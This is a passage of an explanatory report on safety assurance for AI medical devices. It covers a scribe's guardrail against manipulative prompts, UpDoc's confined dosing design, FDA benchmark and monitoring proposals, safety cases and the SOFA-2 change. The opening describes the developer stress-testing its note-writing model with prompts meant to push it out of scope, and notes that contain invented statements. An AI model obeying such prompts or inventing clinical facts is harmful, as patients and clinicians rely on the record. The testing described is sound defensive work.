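The Context Guardrail significantly reduced drift in simulated notes but had no significant effect in real ones. The main reason is that it was designed to handle prompts that make the system misbehave, and every simulated consultation included one from TORTUS's own attempts to do this. Real clinicians typed extra information in only about 15% of consultations, and TORTUS believes they rarely tried to manipulate the software.

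A safeguard against something rare will hardly change an average. Of 580 consultations, 87 had any typed text. If one in 50 of the clinicians' entries contained an out-of-scope instruction, fewer than two of those consultations would have included one, and even a perfect guardrail would have made no visible difference. TORTUS analysed the 87 separately and still found no significant effect, but the group was too small to rule out a moderate one.

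TORTUS concludes that the guardrail protects against an unlikely but serious threat. That may be right, though the tests don't establish how serious the threat is. The company describes its prompts as malicious, but one of them asks the software to "include the patient's most likely diagnosis and recommended treatment plan". A tired doctor could easily type that without bad intent. Such requests may become more common as clinicians learn what the underlying model can do, which would make the guardrail more important.

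Unexpectedly, notes had less drift when clinicians supplied typed text, probably because it gave the software more material to draw on. Part of the improvement comes from how drift is measured, since a statement counts as supported if it appears in either the transcript or the typed text.

### Confining the model to a narrow function

Developers can regain a clear boundary by using the language model for the conversation and ordinary software for the clinical decision. UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, appears to work this way. The FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models.

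The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", but never mentions a language model. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings. The FDA also requires any pre-approved update to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

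Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* draws a similar conclusion from the summary and a patent held by UpDoc's maker. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed clinical protocol. How much clearing UpDoc counts as regulating a language model is debatable. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after the August paper that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

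At its best, this design has the advantages of the infusion pump described at the start. A clinician makes the difficult decision, and engineers can test the calculation against a complete set of rules. A patient can't get a dose above the maximum from the software by persuading the language model, provided that the model can't change the settings or state a dose itself.

The language model can still cause harm by passing on wrong information. Suppose a clinician's rule raises the insulin dose when the average of three morning readings is above 120 mg/dL. A patient reports 110, 115 and 60, but the software records the last as 160. The average becomes 128 instead of 95, so the rule, though applied correctly, dangerously raises the dose for someone whose blood sugar was already too low that morning. Reading each number back to the patient would help, as would taking readings directly from the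 glucose meter, which UpDoc also allows.

The published evidence does not show how often such errors occur. The FDA summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable" because the FDA judged UpDoc equivalent to an existing insulin-dosing product. The company provided software tests and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely, but the summary gives no error rate for the conversation. IntuitionLabs traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford, published in 2023, of a voice-based system for adjusting insulin. That trial of a predecessor is useful evidence, but the language models in the later product could make different mistakes.

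Clearance without clinical studies isn't unusual for AI devices. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance studies.

The main weakness of confinement is that it stops a model from helping with many things patients need. A patient who asks UpDoc whether a new rash could be an infection needs help that a dose calculator can't provide, and may ask a general chatbot instead. Developers can also confine a model less tightly, by restricting its sources instead of its function. Prof Valmed, which according to the same article was the first language model to receive European approval as a Class IIb device, searches for answers in a curated database of guidelines and published literature. It can answer far more questions than UpDoc, so its developers have many more answers to check.

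### Reasoning backward from likely use

Developers can instead start with who will use a product and what they will probably do with it, whether or not the intended-use statement permits it. For each likely use, they ask what the person would do with the answer, how a wrong answer could hurt someone, and what would prevent that harm. This is also hazard analysis, but the sepsis team started from a known clinical task.

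This approach is easiest to justify for a product whose real uses are obvious even if its maker disclaims them. In an opinion article in *AI in Medicine* calling for FDA action, Martin and Peile (2026) argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, already functions as an unregulated medical device. They say that its intended use includes diagnosis and referral based on symptoms, and that it has no real safeguards against use for other purposes, which they consider highly likely to happen on a large scale. Even if they are wrong about the law, a safety analysis of such a product should include the case of someone with chest pain asking whether to go to hospital.

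No list could cover everything people might ask, so analysts need to group the questions. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposed doing this by placing each function on a grid. One axis is how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting on its own. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

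Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to seek emergency care is high-risk, although both only provide information. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

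Several details of the proposal suit conversational products. Under it, a directive answer is no less directive when "talk to your doctor" is added. Risk may be higher when the user is a patient, who often can't check the answer. Assessors would also consider whole conversations, because one that starts with general information can gradually turn into advice. The Numan health coach shows the need for this, since its harmless features could combine into a diagnosis.

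Grouping by consequence makes the task more manageable. Thousands of questions about chest pain, breathlessness and sudden weakness all raise the issue of whether the person needs urgent care, and developers can test how the software handles that issue without predicting every question. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid leaves open which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, and how it relates to the three existing risk classes.

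The deeper weakness is that developers have to guess how people will use the system. TORTUS's engineers built a guardrail against out-of-scope instructions from users, but invented statements in routine notes turned out to be more common. The MHRA's expert advisers warned that manufacturers may optimise for situations that rarely arise and miss the variation that occurs in practice. Evidence from real use can correct these guesses. TORTUS gathered some by running its tests on live consultations without storing the consultations, and a developer could do the same during a trial, before selling the product widely.

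### Assessing competence

The third approach treats the software somewhat like a doctor. Medical schools test students' knowledge and skills on a sample of cases, not on every patient they will meet, then supervise the new doctor's work and continue to check performance. The FDA's discussion paper proposes something similar for devices that use generative AI.

The paper sets out ideas for comment and does not change any rules. According to Innolitics, developers would first *benchmark* the device, which means testing it on large sets of cases without involving patients' care. The FDA suggests ten areas, and developers would select those that fit the product's use and risk. They include:

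- recognising an emergency, without sending everyone to hospital
- staying within scope when users apply pressure, without refusing reasonable requests
- admitting uncertainty
- asking follow-up questions and considering enough possible diagnoses
- calculating doses
- giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions
- working equally well for people with different accents and levels of literacy

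Clinical confirmation would follow, with five options listed here from least to most demanding: tests on past patients' data, running the software in the background of real care, consultations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not all would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice".

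*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would require device makers to test the finished product, not just the underlying model. The product's instructions, data sources and safeguards can change what the model does, as the Shell did for TORTUS. Because many of these models belong to other companies, the FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer could describe the model's training data and known failures. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. Innolitics notes that the FDA itself is concerned that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

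The strongest argument for competence testing is that it doesn't require a complete list of uses. If a model correctly recognises emergencies across hundreds of varied test conversations, that is some evidence that it will do so in conversations nobody has tested. Competence testing can also cover valuable functions that confinement would remove.

The comparison between language models and doctors is weakest when test results are used to predict performance on untested cases. Examiners can generalize from a doctor's exam results partly because they know that the candidate has spent years with patients, and that people who can diagnose a rare disease can usually also notice when a patient has misunderstood a question. A language model's abilities need not come in the same combinations, so it may diagnose the disease very well but miss the misunderstanding.

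### Do test scores predict performance in use?

TORTUS's results allow a direct comparison between simulated and real consultations, but only for note-writing. With both safeguards on, 0.2% of chunks were unsupported in simulated notes, compared with 1.1% in real ones. A hospital relying on the simulated result would have expected about a fifth of the errors that occurred. Quality also varied far more among real notes than among simulated ones. Real recordings have background noise, interruptions and several people talking at once.

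The safeguards also helped less in real consultations than in the simulation, cutting the share of affected notes by 19 percentage points instead of 46. The simulated notes looked worse than the real ones without safeguards but better with them, so a developer couldn't have corrected the simulated results by assuming that real consultations always produce worse notes.

Scores for a model working alone can also mislead, because patients often receive its advice through a clinician. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians often left out the AI's good recommendations, so testing the software alone would have measured advice that many patients would never have received.

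Patients who use a model directly create a further difficulty, because exam questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 90% of cases when it has the decisive symptom and in 30% when it doesn't. If only 60% of patients mention that symptom, the model will be right for

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%

of them. These numbers are invented, but the exam would report 90%. A better exam would make the model find out the symptom by asking, which is why the FDA's proposals for follow-up questions and trained actors seem more valuable than another test of medical knowledge.

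Innolitics reports that the FDA lists three weaknesses of public benchmarks: the model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score too highly for the test to distinguish between them, and the cases may not represent real patients. Keeping the questions private helps with the first weakness but not necessarily with the other two.

Grading long answers is expensive, and the FDA is open to using a language model as the judge if the model meets the same standards of independence as a human expert. Innolitics welcomes this and suggests that experts could grade 1,000 answers to train a judge, which would then grade the remaining thousands. That could work if experts keep checking a sample of the judge's decisions, particularly on dangerous cases. A judge trained on typical answers may be least reliable on the unusual ones that testers most need to find.

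Benchmarks are still useful, because a model that misses emergencies in a test will probably miss them in use, and a bad score is therefore a good reason to stop. A model that scores well still needs testing with real users, since a good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one. The FDA seems to accept this, acknowledging that benchmarking "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in clinical use.

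The FDA has also asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in MedTech Dive) if manufacturers monitor their devices closely after release. Innolitics, which would help clients build such monitoring, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before release tests one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody could have predicted.

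Accepting more uncertainty before release is easier to justify for products whose errors can be found soon afterwards. Software can compare a TORTUS note with a transcript of the consultation, so the manufacturer can find many errors within minutes, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, there is no comparable record to check the advice against. The manufacturer may never learn what happened to that person, so the regulator would have little evidence after release to make up for the uncertainty it had accepted.

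## Building the safety case and keeping it true in use

Before switching on a sepsis dosing adviser, a hospital might have a hazard analysis, test results, a simulation with its own doctors and perhaps a clinical trial. The safety case is the argument that connects this evidence to a conclusion about patient safety. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, note that British defence, nuclear and railway organisations must produce safety cases, and that NHS clinical safety standards in England also require them.

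### A safety case for the sepsis adviser

The top claim might be that "when intensive-care doctors at this hospital use version 1.0 of the adviser as its intended-use statement describes, patients with sepsis are at no greater risk than under current care." This claim covers only one hospital, one version, one group of users and the patients described in the statement drafted earlier.

The team then divides the top claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For each one, the team records its assumptions and what discovery would defeat the claim.

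| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Workflow mapping and hazard analysis with clinicians | The people involved know how care works at night and under pressure | A near miss of a kind missing from the list |
| The software rarely recommends a dangerous dose in those hazards | Tests on records from each hazardous scenario | The record matches the patient | Fluid given in an ambulance is missing from the record |
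| Doctors stop most of the dangerous recommendations | A simulation with the doctors who will use the software | Doctors know things that the software doesn't | The doctor relies on the same fluid total |
| Staff use the software only as stated | Training and restricted log-ins | Nobody else needs it badly enough to get round the limits | The emergency department borrows a log-in |
| Patients do at least as well as under current care | A randomised trial | Patients and practice resemble those in the trial | The unit starts admitting many more patients with heart failure |

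The missing ambulance fluid defeats the second and third claims at once, so they are not independent layers of protection. A team is more likely to notice this if it writes the claims' assumptions side by side. A team that notices won't estimate how many dangerous doses get through by multiplying the software's error rate by the doctors' miss rate.

An incomplete specification weakens the safety case mainly through the first claim. If a hazardous situation is missing from the team's list, nobody tests for it, and the safety case looks as strong as before. The team can't remove this weakness, but it can state the gaps it knows about. If the safety case includes a statement such as "We have no evidence about patients whose fluid losses nobody measured", the hospital can decide to treat those patients without the adviser.

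### Hazards that come from deployment

Jia and colleagues studied Paige Prostate Suite, software that looks for cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies and grades any it finds. The team included two employees of the software's maker. The cancer detector already had regulatory approval in the US and the UK, and three NHS trusts were trying it out. The team wanted to know what could still go wrong once a hospital connected the software to its own systems, and used one of the trusts as an example.

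That hospital did not want the software to have access to patients' identities, so its laboratory system removes the identity from each slide before sending it and matches the result to the patient afterwards. If the matching fails, a pathologist could see one patient's result with another patient's slide. Testing the cancer detector would not reveal this mismatch, because the detector could be right about both slides. As a safeguard, the laboratory system creates a unique web address for each patient, and pathologists open the results through it. With this safeguard, the researchers judged the overall risk of a missed cancer to be the same as during development.

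They used the SHARD guidewords on the clinical workflow and again on the flow of data between computer systems. Their eight hazards included a missed cancer, a false alarm, a late result, and a cancer grade that differs from the pathologist's. They called such a grade "discrepant" instead of "wrong" because pathologists often disagree about grades.

The harm from a missed slide depends partly on how the laboratory prepares its samples. At this hospital, staff cut each sample at three levels and spread these over two slides, so a cancer that the software misses on one slide may still show up on the other. Some laboratories put all three levels on a single slide, which removes that second chance.

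Pathologists also use the output in different ways. The FDA approved the detector only for second reading, in which it checks a diagnosis the pathologist has already made. The NHS pathologists could open the output while still reviewing the slides, a use that the UK approval covers. Evidence from second reading only partly supports this use, because a pathologist who already knows the software's answer may search less carefully.

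The safeguards for seven of the eight hazards include an instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, so any doubt about how well clinicians catch software errors affects nearly the whole safety case. The team also rated the probability of each hazard as "low" or "medium". If the hospital later counted four missed cancers in a year, it would need a numerical definition of "low" to decide whether that rating still held.

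### Why a finished safety case goes out of date

The hospital may stop removing patients' identities from the data if it keeps the software after the study. That would change the flow of data, and somebody would have to analyse that flow again.

A sepsis adviser would face many changes like this. Doctors have been moving from fluids towards vasopressors, so the "current care" in the top claim keeps changing. A supplier might alter how the record stores urine output, and doctors may check the advice less as they come to trust it. All of this can happen without anyone modifying the adviser, so its manufacturer may not find out.

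Even the definition of sepsis can change. The intended-use statement relies on the 2016 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores problems in six organ systems. In October 2025, experts released a revised version, SOFA-2, which can use a pulse oximeter reading in place of an arterial blood test and scores urine output relative to body weight.

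Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied the old and new scores to the records of 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection in the US and the Netherlands. The scores agreed on whether a patient had sepsis in 89.6% of cases. Another 5,103 patients (6.8%) had sepsis only under the new score, and 2,646 (3.5%) only under the old one. Switching to the new score would increase the number of patients classed as septic by about 7%, and 13% of those classed as septic under it would not have qualified before.

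The patients who qualify only under the new score are less sick on average. In intensive care, 9.2% of them died, compared with 15.6% of those who had sepsis under both scores. A system trained on patients selected by the old score would have learned from few people like them, and a dose that helps sicker patients may not help them. The two scores also put the start of sepsis at different hours for 39% of the patients who qualified under both, and the AI Clinician's developers chose each patient's data according to when sepsis began.

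Rules that use the total score would also need adjusting. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, the new total on the first day in intensive care was lower than the old one for 60.2% of admissions and higher for 15.3%. A hospital that calls a senior doctor when a patient's score reaches eight would probably make fewer calls after the switch, even if its patients were just as sick.

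Zhu and colleagues advise using both versions of the score until experts agree on updated criteria for sepsis. For the adviser, this could mean keeping the old score as the entry rule while the manufacturer tests the software on the patients whom only the new score identifies. But if the hospital's record supplier replaced the old score in a routine update, the adviser would start recommending doses for patients it had not been tested on, even though its intended-use statement had not changed.

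### Giving each assumption an owner

A hospital and a manufacturer can keep a safety case up to date by measuring whether its assumptions still hold. For each assumption, they agree on a measurement, a threshold, a person to monitor it and an action to take if the threshold is crossed. The figures below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
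| The record contains all recent fluid | Each month, a nurse compares 100 records with ambulance sheets and bedside charts | More than 5 differ by over 500 ml | The unit's lead nurse | Hide fluid recommendations for patients who arrived by ambulance |
| Patients resemble those in the tests | Share of the adviser's patients who qualify only under the new SOFA score | Above 1% | The manufacturer's safety lead | Suspend advice for those patients and test the software on similar records |
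| Doctors stop dangerous recommendations | A second doctor reviews a random sample of accepted advice | More than 1 in 100 is dangerous | The unit's clinical director | Pause advice in the scenarios concerned and retrain staff |
| Only trained intensive-care doctors use the adviser | Log-ins by role and place | Any from outside the unit | The hospital's IT manager | Block access and ask what the person needed |
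| The installed version is the one in the safety case | An automatic check at each start-up | Any mismatch | The hospital's IT manager | Switch the adviser off |

The actions should be agreed beforehand, because otherwise the people deciding what to do about a bad result will include those who bought the adviser and those who have come to depend on it. Each assumption also needs a named owner, because no single organisation can check them all. For example, the manufacturer can't see the ambulance sheets, and the nurse can't tell whether an update has changed the model.

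A broken assumption can also reveal a gap in the specification. A log-in from the emergency department is outside the stated use, but it is evidence that the intended function includes patients the specification leaves out.

The table covers only the assumptions somebody wrote down. If nobody had thought of ambulance fluid, it would have no row and no owner. To find gaps like that, the hospital needs an easy way for staff to report advice that looked odd, even if they can't say why, and someone with time to read the reports.

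### How large a change can monitoring detect?

Suppose 1% of the adviser's recommendations are dangerous and something doubles the rate to 2%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. It then needs about

n = [1.645 √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 790

recommendations, and somebody has to establish whether each was dangerous. In practice, the hospital would raise the alarm at about 13 dangerous ones, when it would normally expect 8.

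A unit with 20 sepsis patients and a new recommendation for each every four hours produces 120 recommendations a day. It would reach 790 in under a week. A change that affects only a rare situation takes far longer to find. In the sepsis safety study, patients with low arterial and low venous pressure accounted for 0.067% of decision points. To collect 790 examples, the unit would need about 1.2 million decision points, which would take 27 years. If 27 such units pooled their records, they could collect that many in one year.

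Bigger failures are much easier to detect. If the rate in that rare situation jumped from 1% to 10%, about 30 examples would be enough to detect the change, and the unit would collect them in roughly a year. By then the adviser would have made about three dangerous recommendations. A single hospital can therefore hope to notice a breakdown in a rare situation, but will almost certainly miss a moderate decline there.

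Frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs this test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹²). It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then take longer to notice a real rise.

Many hospitals would rely on staff to report problems instead of reviewing every recommendation. If staff report one dangerous recommendation in ten, a doubling of the true rate from 1% to 2% appears as a rise in the reported rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the hospital needs about 8,000 recommendations to detect it. If staff also get used to the problem and start reporting only one in twenty, the reported rate stays at 0.1% despite the doubling.

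### Missing outcomes and treatment that hides errors

Hospitals don't always learn what happened to their patients. If a hospital can't trace 5% of its patients and 20% of the rest have died, the true death rate could be anywhere from 19% to 24%. Survival at 90 days is also known too late for a monthly check.

When doctors correct the adviser's errors, some of those errors don't show up in patient outcomes. The adviser might recommend no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed, and the doctor might start a vasopressor anyway. If the patient recovers, the survival figures won't reflect the bad advice. The hospital therefore has to keep every recommendation, the dose the doctor had planned, and the dose the patient received.

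A warning system can appear less accurate than it is because treatment prevents some of the events it predicts. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent half of those deteriorations. Only 150 deteriorations are recorded, so the alert appears to be right 15% of the time when the true figure is 30%. A hospital that required alerts to be right at least 20% of the time would switch off a useful one. If the manufacturer retrained the model on those records, the new version would also underestimate the risk to patients like the 150 who were rescued, just as the pneumonia model underestimated the risk to patients with asthma.

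Some outcome measures depend directly on treatment. Patients gain SOFA points for receiving norepinephrine, and the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors use them. If a hospital judged the AI Clinician by patients' SOFA scores, following its advice could make patients look sicker even if they were no worse off. Zhu and colleagues note that a low dose of norepinephrine scores two points under the new version of SOFA, down from three under the old one, so switching versions would make the same patients look healthier.

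A hospital could avoid much of this by randomly choosing some patients to treat without the adviser and comparing them with the rest, which would amount to running a trial.

### Can a trial stand in for a full specification?

Trials showed that lithium helps people with bipolar disorder, so doctors have prescribed it for decades without fully understanding how it works. One could argue that a sepsis adviser should be judged the same way. If more patients survive when their doctors use it, perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody can write down the right dose for each patient.

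This argument is strong. A trial counts deaths whatever their cause, including causes nobody listed as a hazard. Randomisation also avoids confounding. In the earlier fluid example, past records made giving fluid to everyone look better than the doctors' own choices, when it was actually one percentage point worse. A randomised trial of the two policies would give the right answer, although it would need about 52,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

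Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* that there were few real-world evaluations, and that the combined performance of people and software generally improved less than studies of past data had suggested.

But a trial measures an average over the patients who enrol. If the doctors in the comparison group gave nobody extra fluid, giving it to everyone would save eight more lives per 1,000 patients, and the investigators would report a success. The average would not show the harm to the vulnerable patients, and the benefit might not hold at a hospital with more of them.

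If investigators examined all patients for signs of vulnerability on entry, a trial of about 7,700 people would have an 80% chance of detecting this harm, whereas confirming the overall benefit would take about 83,000. Knowing a little about what the specification leaves out can therefore make a trial smaller and more informative.

The comparison with drugs has limits too. A lithium tablet made this year contains the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trials, but the adviser's next version may behave differently from the one doctors tested. Even the same version may give different advice after a hospital changes how it records fluid. Regulators also do not rely on trials alone for drugs. They know what is in the tablet, require warnings about who should not take it, and keep watching for rare harms.

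A hospital should want a randomised trial before it believes that the adviser improves survival. It would still need the hazard analysis, because the average outcome can be good even when the adviser makes a rare and deadly error.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every update needed a full regulatory assessment, manufacturers would be slow to fix known faults. A *predetermined change control plan* is meant to prevent this delay. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results a new version must achieve. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, the manufacturer can then make certain updates without full reassessment if those updates stay within the agreed scope.

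The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* introduces the five guiding principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA have agreed on for these plans. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes applying the idea to a tool built on a large language model. The MHRA supports such plans, but current UK device regulations do not formally provide for them. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*, a law firm's summary, reports that new draft regulations would provide for them.

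A plan for the sepsis adviser might let the manufacturer retrain the model every year on newer records, as long as the inputs and users stayed the same and the model passed the tests in every hazardous scenario. Adding nurses as users or including patients with brain injuries would need separate approval.

The manufacturer should compare every new version with the original release as well as with the previous version. If each version is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule. The manufacturer also needs fresh test records from time to time, because if it keeps testing new versions on the same records, it will eventually pick one that suits those records unusually well.

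A change control plan has the same weakness as a specification, because somebody has to foresee what it should cover. The plan would probably cover retraining, but it would be less likely to cover a new organ-failure score, which changes the group of patients but not the software.

### The UK National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

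The Commission concluded that regulators had designed current approaches mostly for products that change little and are easier to assess in a single review. Because AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one setting to another, the Commission wants them monitored throughout their working life. It also recommends a route for authorising changes in advance, which would give change control plans a clearer place in the UK system.

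Another recommendation is that the MHRA authorise new models in stages. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorisation after demonstrating safety in real use. If four units of the size described above supervised the sepsis adviser for a year, they would collect about 175,000 decision points, of which only about 118 would involve both low arterial and low venous pressure. That is enough to detect a rise from 1% to 10% in the share of recommendations that are dangerous in these cases, but not a rise to 2%. Hospitals in the later stages would therefore have to keep pooling their data to find smaller problems.

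HTN's trade press article *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives more detail about who would do this work. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out which risk controls each is responsible for. Otherwise, it warns, frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also recommends more regular performance reports and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Contracts like these would be a natural place to name the owners in the table above.

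The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. This could correct the common assumption that a technology must be safe if it is in use. Some patients and hospital staff said this when Sujan and colleagues interviewed them about an AI-based infusion pump.

Some products could still go unmonitored. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, some software solely for transcribing or summarising consultations does not count as a medical device, so the Commission's proposals for devices would not cover it. However, the Commission also recommends updating the definition of a device. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it has opened an investigation into this kind of software in hospitals.

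Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices and a 2027 consultation on classifying them. The third phase of its AI Airlock will test ways to monitor devices in use.

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said in the MHRA announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do all this. Her concern seems justified. If a nurse took ten minutes to compare each record with the ambulance sheet and bedside chart, the monthly check of 100 records, which is just one row of the table, would take nearly 17 hours.
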